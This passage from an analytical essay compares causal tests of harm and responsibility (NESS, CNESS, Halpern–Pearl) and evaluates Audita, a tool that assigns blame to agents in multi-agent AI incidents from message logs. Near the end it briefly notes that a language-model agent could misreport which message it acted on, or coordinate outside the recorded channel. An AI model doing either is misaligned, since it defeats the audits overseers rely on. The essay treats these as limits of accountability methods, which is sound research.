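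So the NESS and CNESS versions no longer explain why doctors prefer treatment 1. If the only options in the model were treatment 1 and no treatment, the harm of treatment 1 would fall to 0, because anyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died untreated. But the explanation would then depend on leaving a real option out of the model.

### What the NESS version gets wrong

In the dosing example the two harms add up to 2, although the patient lost only 1. With ten such systems they would add up to 10. The 2022 definition has a similar problem with the seven units of pollution. Any three discharges form a cause, so 35 different groups each do the full harm. *Quantifying Harm* adds up harms across victims, not across causes, and neither definition gives amounts that we can treat as shares of a loss. This may be acceptable for liability, since the court in *Kingston* also charged one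 of two wrongdoers with the entire loss. Dividing the loss into shares requires a further rule. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives each dosing system 1/2, for a total of 1, but it gives each of the seven polluters 1/3, for a total of 7/3.

Small contributions also count in full. If a million units of a pollutant are enough to cause an injury and two million sources release one unit each, each source does the whole harm under the NESS version. CNESS gives the same result, because releasing nothing would not have contributed to the injury. The default utility doesn't change this, since it applies to the injury, not to the size of anyone's contribution.

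If the definition of harm uses the NESS test, not bombing the refugees can count as harming them. When the drone does not bomb them and the rebels kill them, the drone's not bombing is a NESS cause of the deaths, just as Suzy's not throwing is a NESS cause of the shattering. No choice of default utility avoids this result without also implying that the rebels did not harm the refugees, because the outcome is the same for both.

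CNESS does remove it, because bombing would have led to the deaths along a shorter causal path. But the exception for inaccurate throws applies here too. If the model includes the drone's aim and its bombs would have missed, then not dropping them is a CNESS cause of the deaths, so the drone would count as harming the refugees.

An example that Richens and colleagues use against the 2022 definition is also a problem for CNESS. A soldier is drowning, and an officer has a duty to rescue him if possible. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Richens and colleagues think the officer did no harm, since the soldier would have died anyway. Under the 2022 definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because the soldier would survive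 a rescue attempt if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. Under the CNESS version, the officer also harmed the soldier, because a rescue attempt would have led to the death through a different sharpshooter.

A default utility can keep Batman's decision to keep the golf clubs from counting as harm, but it does not resolve a variant from Richens and colleagues. Alice decides not to give Bob a golf club, unaware that seeing it would have scared off Eve, who then robs him. Eve's robbery counts as harm only if the default is higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice's decision also counts as harm, since Bob would have been better off with the club. Changing the causal clause to NESS or CNESS does not help, because every but-for cause is also a NESS and CNESS cause.

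The problem is that a default utility applies to an outcome no matter who caused it, while Northcott's contrasts can differ from person to person. If a friend promises to water someone's plants and forgets, the friend has harmed the owner, but the Queen of England has not, though she didn't water them either. For Northcott, the relevant contrast is the friend watering the plants, because the friend was supposed to. Richens and colleagues' default action works similarly. A modeler using default utilities could get the same result by leaving "the Queen waters the plants" out of the model, but then the choice of variables would again depend on a judgment about duties.

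Defaults can also make a definition miss a harm that somebody else has repaired. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from his credit card, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. Bob ends up with the $1 he started with. If the default is $1, H1 and N1 both fail, so the theft does not count as harming him. Richens and colleagues point out that the default would have to rise with the amount stolen for the theft to count in full.

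| Problem with the NESS version | Does CNESS remove it? | Does the default utility remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate harms add up to more than the loss | no | no |
| A tiny contribution does the full harm | no | no |
| Holding fire harms the victims of someone else's attack | usually | no |
| Failing to benefit someone is a harm | no | yes, unless someone else harms them by the same outcome |
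| A repaired harm does not count | no | only with an artificially high default |

### Attributing harm and choosing actions

An investigator who knows what both dosing systems ordered can use the NESS version to find out which orders contributed to the injury. A system choosing an action has to compare what would happen under each option, and avoiding NESS causes of harm is not always a good way to choose.

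The drone example illustrates this. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.4 to the camp belonging to the rebels. Bombing the camp saves the refugees if it belongs to the rebels, and they die if it doesn't, so bombing gives them a 0.4 chance of survival. If the drone holds fire, they are certain to die.

| | Chance that the refugees survive | Expected harm, NESS version | Expected harm, CNESS version or 2022 definition |
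|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

A drone that minimized CNESS harm would hold fire, and the refugees would all die. Holding fire is a cause of the deaths only if the camp is the rebels', while bombing is a cause of them if it is the refugees'. The 2022 definition gives the same numbers, so the NESS test is not the source of the problem. The plain NESS version favors bombing, but only because it also attributes to the drone deaths that it could not have prevented. Adding expected utility reduces the problem. A drone that maximized U − λh, with CNESS harm as h, would still bomb if λ were below 2.

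*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* contains a similar example with two assassins and a bomb. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on a switch that sets the bomb off. If the second turns on another switch, the bomb is certain to explode. But because of the wiring, the second assassin's chance of *causing* the explosion is 0.4 with that switch on and 0.6 with it off. To minimize the chance of causing the explosion, the second assassin would therefore have to turn the switch on, which guarantees that the bomb explodes.

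Beckers puts the probability of the outcome first. An agent whose action is a CNESS cause of an outcome is responsible for it if the agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. If no alternative would have, the agent is still responsible if one of them would have left the outcome equally likely and made the agent less likely to cause it. Without this second condition, nobody would be responsible for the death in cases like a firing squad, where each member expects the victim to die whatever they do.

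A system that followed this rule would bomb the camp in the drone example, because bombing makes the refugees' deaths less likely. The rule also works for the dosing systems. If A knows that B has already ordered a harmful dose, the penalty on counterfactual harm gives A no reason to order a safe one. Under Beckers's rule, A would be responsible for the injury if it ordered a harmful dose, because it could have ordered a safe one, which would not have been a cause of the injury.

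Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus a weight α times the increase in the probability of causing it. If A believes that B orders a harmful dose for one patient in ten, A's degree of responsibility for ordering a harmful dose is 0.9 + α. If A knows that B has ordered a harmful dose, the degree falls to α, so A's knowledge reduces A's responsibility but does not remove it.

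Bellot and colleagues' expected version of the causal account would miss this case. It measures how likely a bad outcome would have been under the other decision, given that the baseline decision had a good outcome. If the baseline is a safe order from A, the patient can be well only if B's order was safe too. The measure therefore leaves out every case in which both orders are harmful.

A NESS penalty can also stop a system from doing something useful that makes nobody worse off. Suppose seven plants are each discharging a unit of pollution into a river, and five units are enough to cause an injury with a loss of 1. Keeping an eighth plant running is worth 0.1 to its customers, but its controller can do so only by discharging another unit. The injury will happen either way, so the discharge has a counterfactual harm of 0, and a controller that penalized counterfactual harm would keep the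 plant running. But the discharge would be a NESS cause of the injury, with a harm of 1, so a controller that maximized U − λh with NESS or CNESS harm would shut the plant down whenever λ was above 0.1.

This looks like a clear mistake if the other seven plants will discharge whatever happens, but it is less clear if all eight have the same kind of controller. With the counterfactual penalty, once all eight are discharging, none does better by stopping, because the other seven units are more than enough to cause the injury. With the NESS penalty and λ above 0.1, each does better by stopping as long as at least four others are discharging. If they adjust one at a time, they stop until only four are still discharging, which is too few to injure anyone.

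## Applying the tests to incidents with several AI systems

When an accident involves several AI agents, investigators often have a log of the messages the agents sent each other. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that turns such a log into a structural causal model and grades each agent's responsibility for the outcome. Earlier tools identify a single agent as responsible, often the wrong one. On Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, the best language-model judges picked the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. A tool that can identify only one agent will also miss at least one when two agents each did enough to cause the harm.

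### From messages to variables

Each message in Audita has a signed author, some content, references to the earlier messages its author was acting on, and a statement of its intended effect. The operator defines the outcome, for example that a robot comes within half a meter of a person. Audita traces the references backwards from that event, and every message it finds becomes a variable, set to 1 if present and 0 if absent. If an agent didn't send a message it had a duty to send, such as an order to halt, the omission also becomes a variable. The equations are based on the references and the recorded behavior of the machines.

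Audita then checks whether each command's effect reached the outcome, a step that Du and Chen call the production gate. Suppose one agent orders a robot to speed up, a supervisor halts the robot before the order takes effect, and a later order from another agent leads to a collision. The first order changed nothing, so Audita excludes it before grading. The gate serves the same purpose as the "hit" variables in the rock-throwing model.

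Audita grades the remaining messages with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. A cause X* with witness W* has the grade

1 / (|X*| + |W*|),

where the bars stand for the number of variables. An agent's responsibility is the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. If two agents independently send harmful commands and either is sufficient, only the pair is a cause, with an empty witness, so each agent gets 1/2. If both commands went through the same dispatcher, the dispatcher gets 1, because the harm depended on it, but Audita marks it as a "conduit" if it only passed on what it received. The grades are not shares of the harm and need not add up to 1.

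Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the system without that cause and checks that the harm becomes less likely. The final verdict lists each agent's duties, breaches and responsibility, and the severity of the harm. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and its responsibility is above 0.

One problem is that the formula counts messages instead of agents. If a single agent sends harmful orders to two pumps, and either dose is enough to injure the patient, the agent's responsibility is 1/2 even though no one else contributed. With ten such orders, it would be 1/10. Du and Chen say that an agent's grade doesn't depend on how it divides its output into messages, but their proof covers only messages that have an effect together, not messages that are each sufficient on their own. Counting the agents in a cause instead of the messages would avoid this problem.

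### Results on math problems and simulated accidents

In the first experiment, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked together on math word problems from the public dataset GSM8K. The main language model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Du and Chen ran three sets of 480 cases and deliberately introduced faults of kinds that earlier research had found in multi-agent systems. For the second experiment, they built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated accidents in a facility with several robots, and drew 300 incidents for each causal structure.

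The experiments compared Audita with several other methods. A language-model judge reads the transcript and names a culprit. Single-site scoring changes one message at a time and checks whether the outcome changes, which is in effect the but-for test. Shapley values average the difference an agent makes across the possible groups of other agents. The CulpaBench experiments also included a detector that picks the most unusual message. The table shows the responsibility error, which is the total difference between the reported and true responsibilities of all the agents, so lower is better.

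| Method | GSM8K | CulpaBench, two sufficient commands | CulpaBench, average of five structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audita, full version | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Audita, without the answer key | 0.159 | | |
| Audita, without duties | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.367 |
| Judge reading the whole transcript | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.303 |
| Single-site scoring | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.452 |
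| Anomaly detector | | 1.000 | 0.900 |

CulpaBench includes pairs of incidents with identical transcripts. In one incident, two commands took effect, while in the other, a lock on the second machine kept its command from doing anything. Methods that read only the transcript have to give both incidents the same verdict, but Audita distinguished them every time. In 300 further accidents that no agent caused, Audita blamed no agent. The judges named an agent in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

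These results are weaker evidence for the causal test than they look, because the "true" responsibilities in CulpaBench are themselves Chockler–Halpern degrees, limited to agents that breached a duty. A separate program computed them, so the zeros show that Audita applies its definition correctly, but not that the definition is right.

On GSM8K, the causal part of Audita did no better than single-site scoring (both had an error of 0.408), and the improvement came from adding duties. This makes sense because in 138 of 145 failures, a solver made a mistake and the aggregator could have prevented the wrong answer by doing its duty. The outcome depended on both the mistake and the missed duty, and the but-for test already handles such cases. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

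Only the simulated accidents test overdetermination. Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents, none of which involved overdetermination. Du and Chen included it because lawyers and philosophers regard it as a hard case. The records go back to 1984, so many probably concern ordinary industrial robots. They are weak evidence of how often several AI agents will each do enough to cause the same harm.

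### Does Audita agree with the NESS test?

Du and Chen say that Audita's method coincides with the NESS test in monotone models, and that its results should therefore be familiar to lawyers. In a monotone model, adding a message can never prevent another message or the harm. The proof has three steps:

1. No witness is needed. Removing a message can only remove others, and holding those others in place can only make the harm more likely. If the harm disappears with them held in place, it also disappears without holding them.
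2. List every minimal set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Removing a group of messages prevents the harm exactly when the group includes at least one member of every set on the list. The smallest such groups are the modified Halpern–Pearl causes.
3. Every member of a minimal sufficient set belongs to one of these groups, so the parts of modified causes are exactly the NESS causes.

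The seven units of pollution, for example, form 21 sufficient sets of five, and a group needs at least three units to include a member of every set.

The first and third steps seem sound, but the second assumes that removing one candidate leaves the others in place. Suppose that an orchestrator, an agent that directs other agents, broadcasts an order for a harmful dose. One pump obeys the broadcast directly, and a sub-agent copies the order to a second pump. Either dose is enough to injure the patient. Let O stand for the broadcast, S for the sub-agent's order and Y for the injury:

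- S = O
- Y = O ∨ S

These are the same equations as in the obedient gang example, which Beckers uses against the modified definition. Removing the broadcast also removes the sub-agent's order, so only the broadcast is a modified cause, just as only the gang leader was. The orchestrator therefore gets 1 and the sub-agent gets 0, although both are NESS causes. By the second step, the only cause should instead be the pair, and each agent should get 1/2, because the model is monotone and its minimal sufficient sets are {O} and {S}.

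The claimed equivalence is therefore false in general, but it holds when no candidate influences another, as with two independent planners. None of CulpaBench's named structures has the same form as the broadcast.

The difference matters for the verdict. If the sub-agent had a duty not to exceed a maximum dose, Audita would report that the sub-agent breached the duty but was not responsible for the injury. It would report the same for a sub-agent whose pump was locked. The gate is meant to separate these two cases, and it does keep the order that reached the patient, but the grading then sets that sub-agent's responsibility to 0.

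The result also depends on how the orchestrator sends its orders. If it sends separate messages to the pump and the sub-agent instead of one broadcast, removing either message still leaves a harmful dose. The orchestrator's responsibility then falls from 1 to 1/2 and the sub-agent's rises from 0 to 1/2, even though the sub-agent acts exactly as before. Under the NESS test, both agents are causes in either case.

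Most people seem to think that an agent that obeys an order is still a cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it did. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the user's causal role at 82 and the AI's at 62.2 on average. The average blame ratings were 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. When the user asked the AI only to make money and the AI chose to hack the accounts, the causal ratings were 50.9 for the user and 79.5 for the AI.

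In these stories the loss depended on both the user and the AI, so the stories don't test overdetermination. Carro and Lagnado also found that people gave a human a higher causal rating than an AI for the same action, so who gave the orders may not explain the whole gap. Participants gave the obedient system less responsibility, but they still gave it some.

### Backup agents

A backup agent that acts only if the first agent fails makes the model non-monotone, because the first agent's command prevents the backup's. Let A be 1 if the first agent orders a harmful dose and B be 1 if the backup does:

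- B = ¬A
- Y = A ∨ B

These equations are the same as those in Beckers's trainee and supervisor example. If the first agent orders the dose, its order is a cause under both the NESS test and the modified definition. The modified definition requires B = 0 as a witness, so the grade is 1/2. The first agent therefore gets the same grade as each of two agents that both ordered harmful doses, even though it was the only one that acted.

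Audita might not reach even this result, because the backup sent no message and so has no variable. In CulpaBench, a re-run deletes commands from a fixed record, so the backup would never step in and the first agent would get 1. If the agents were run again instead, the backup would order the dose and the patient would still be injured, so Audita would not report the first agent as a cause unless it first added a variable for the backup's silence.

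Now suppose the first agent crashes and the backup orders the harmful dose. The first agent's silence triggered the backup, so it is a NESS cause of the injury, but it is not a cause under the modified definition or CNESS. The plain NESS test gives the worse verdict in this case.

The modified definition does worse if a third agent had sent the first agent a faulty dosage table before the crash. Like loading the unfired gun, sending the table is part of a modified cause, with a grade of 1/2, but is not a NESS cause. Audita uses the modified definition for grading, but its gate corrects this mistake by excluding the sending of the table, because nothing from the table reached the patient.

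| Incident | Agent | Grade under the modified definition | NESS cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent orders | either agent | 1/2 | yes |
| One broadcast | orchestrator | 1 | yes |
| One broadcast | sub-agent | 0 | yes |
| Separate messages | orchestrator | 1/2 | yes |
| Separate messages | sub-agent | 1/2 | yes |
| First agent acts, backup idle | first agent | 1/2 | yes |
| First agent crashes, backup acts | first agent | 0 | yes |
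| First agent crashes, backup acts | backup | 1 | yes |
| First agent crashes, backup acts | sender of the unused table | 1/2 | no |

### What the agents believed

Audita judges agents by their duties, whereas Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* uses their beliefs, building on a 2012 account by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. In Beckers's version of that account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action was a direct NESS cause of the outcome and it believed that some other action was less likely to be one.

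Beckers's own rule changes both parts, since it uses CNESS and puts the probability of the outcome first.

The causal condition needs changing because Braham and van Hees use game theory, where a single equation links the agents' strategies to the outcome. The equation has no intermediate steps, so they cannot distinguish an assassin whose bullet hit from one whose bullet arrived too late. Backups are also a problem. In one example, Jones poisons Smith, and Black would have manipulated Jones into shooting Smith if Jones had not poisoned him. Black's strategy counts as a cause of the death, although Black never carried it out. By the same reasoning, a backup agent with standing instructions would count as a cause of harm that the first agent did alone. Braham and van Hees admit that their test can't handle conditional strategies like Black's, but reply that the example is about Jones.

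Allowing chains of NESS causes isn't enough, because one assassin's failure to shoot would then count as a cause of a death that a second assassin brings about. The first assassin would even be responsible for the death if they had mistaken the gun for a flare gun that could have warned the victim. CNESS avoids this result.

We can apply Beckers's degree of responsibility to the orchestrator and the sub-agent, with α again as the weight on the probability of causing the outcome. The orchestrator knows that the patient will be injured if it sends the broadcast and safe if it doesn't, so its degree is 1 + α. The sub-agent's degree depends on what it knows:

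- If it knows that the first pump is also delivering a harmful dose, its degree is α.
- If it thinks its own pump is the only one, its degree is 1 + α.
- If it has no idea that the dose is harmful, its degree is 0.

This seems better than a fixed grade of 0 or 1/2. Obedience doesn't excuse the sub-agent, because Beckers treats any action that results from the correct operation of an AI system's program as under the system's control. But calculating the degree requires probabilities for what each system believed, and a message log may not contain them.

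Halpern also separates causation from knowledge by defining an agent's degree of blame as its average responsibility over the situations it considered possible. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, that marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Registered duties are easier to check than beliefs, but the finding of culpability depends on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases.

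### Running times

Testing a cause under the original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions requires finding a witness and then checking that the outcome survives a family of further interventions. Lee and Bareinboim note that this puts the problem in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. The modified definition drops the second step, so testing a single fact only requires finding a witness, which is a problem in NP. Causes made up of several facts, however, also require a search through groups of variables.

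Audita searches exhaustively, and its running time roughly doubles with each added candidate. It took 0.02 seconds with two interacting candidates, 0.92 seconds with eight, 15 seconds with 12 and 62.1 seconds with 14.

Lee and Bareinboim tested several definitions on random models with up to 20 yes-or-no variables. They generated 50 models for each setting and stopped any calculation that took more than 10 seconds. With at most three inputs per equation, their algorithm for the productive definition had a median time of under a second at 20 variables. The programs for the modified Halpern–Pearl, BV and CNESS definitions exceeded the limit beyond about 12 variables. The advantage shrank as the number of inputs per equation grew. Lee and Bareinboim also proved that their algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the number of variables if the number of inputs per equation and the length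 of the longest path stay bounded.

The result for BV probably reflects the program used to test it, not the definition. To find the direct NESS causes of a variable, a program can treat each input as either listed at its actual value or free to take one of two values. This gives 3ᵏ combinations for k inputs, or 27 for three. A model with 20 variables, each with at most three inputs, then needs at most 540 evaluations, followed by a simple search for chains. The BV definition requires repeating this once with the candidate changed, which should take a small fraction of a second. CNESS can take longer because it may have to compare many routes.

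The NESS test becomes slow when many agents contribute directly to the same outcome. With 20 inputs, there are about 3.5 billion combinations to check. For a simple threshold, as in the pollution case, one can count units instead.

In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Camilo Sarmiento and colleagues implement the NESS test without structural equations. They describe the world as a series of states and specify what each event requires and changes. They translate their definition into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy the rules. They prove that the translation is sound and complete, so the program finds all the causes under their definition and no others.

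In the main example, automated agents run a speaker factory and a medicine factory beside a lake. Wastewater from either factory is enough to leave a village without drinking water. The medicine factory's wastewater is harmful only because its treatment plant has broken down. If both agents start production at once, both starts and the broken treatment plant are causes. If the speaker factory starts hours earlier, only its start is a cause, because the lake is already too polluted when the medicine factory's wastewater arrives. The order of events is enough to distinguish the two cases, so the model needs no extra variables like those in the rock-throwing example.

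The method assumes that events are deterministic and time moves in separate steps. This suits a simple controller better than a group of language models, which may respond differently when run again.

### Agreeing on the model

All these methods need a correct model of the incident and agreement about its variables. As Halpern points out, the definition doesn't specify what makes one model better than another. In the orchestrator case, the choice between one message variable and two alone changes the sub-agent's grade from 0 to 1/2.

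In Audita, the agents supply much of the causal model through their references. Suppose two planners each propose the same unsafe action to a dispatcher. If the dispatcher's command refers to both proposals, each planner gets a grade of 1/2, but if it refers to only one, that planner gets 1 and the other gets 0. Du and Chen treat a reference as an admission by its author. But a language model could misreport which message it acted on, and the grades would be wrong even if the log was complete and nobody had tampered with it.

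Agents can also influence each other outside the log. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the recorded channel, Audita could not detect 0.157 of the responsibility, but it did not assign too much responsibility to anyone as a result.

Re-running an incident exactly requires fixed model weights, random seeds and software versions. For models that a company hosts and may change, Audita can give only statistical results. Most of Audita's advantage disappears when an investigator has only a fixed transcript. On Who&When, a reduced version of Audita that only read the transcripts named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the language-model judges.
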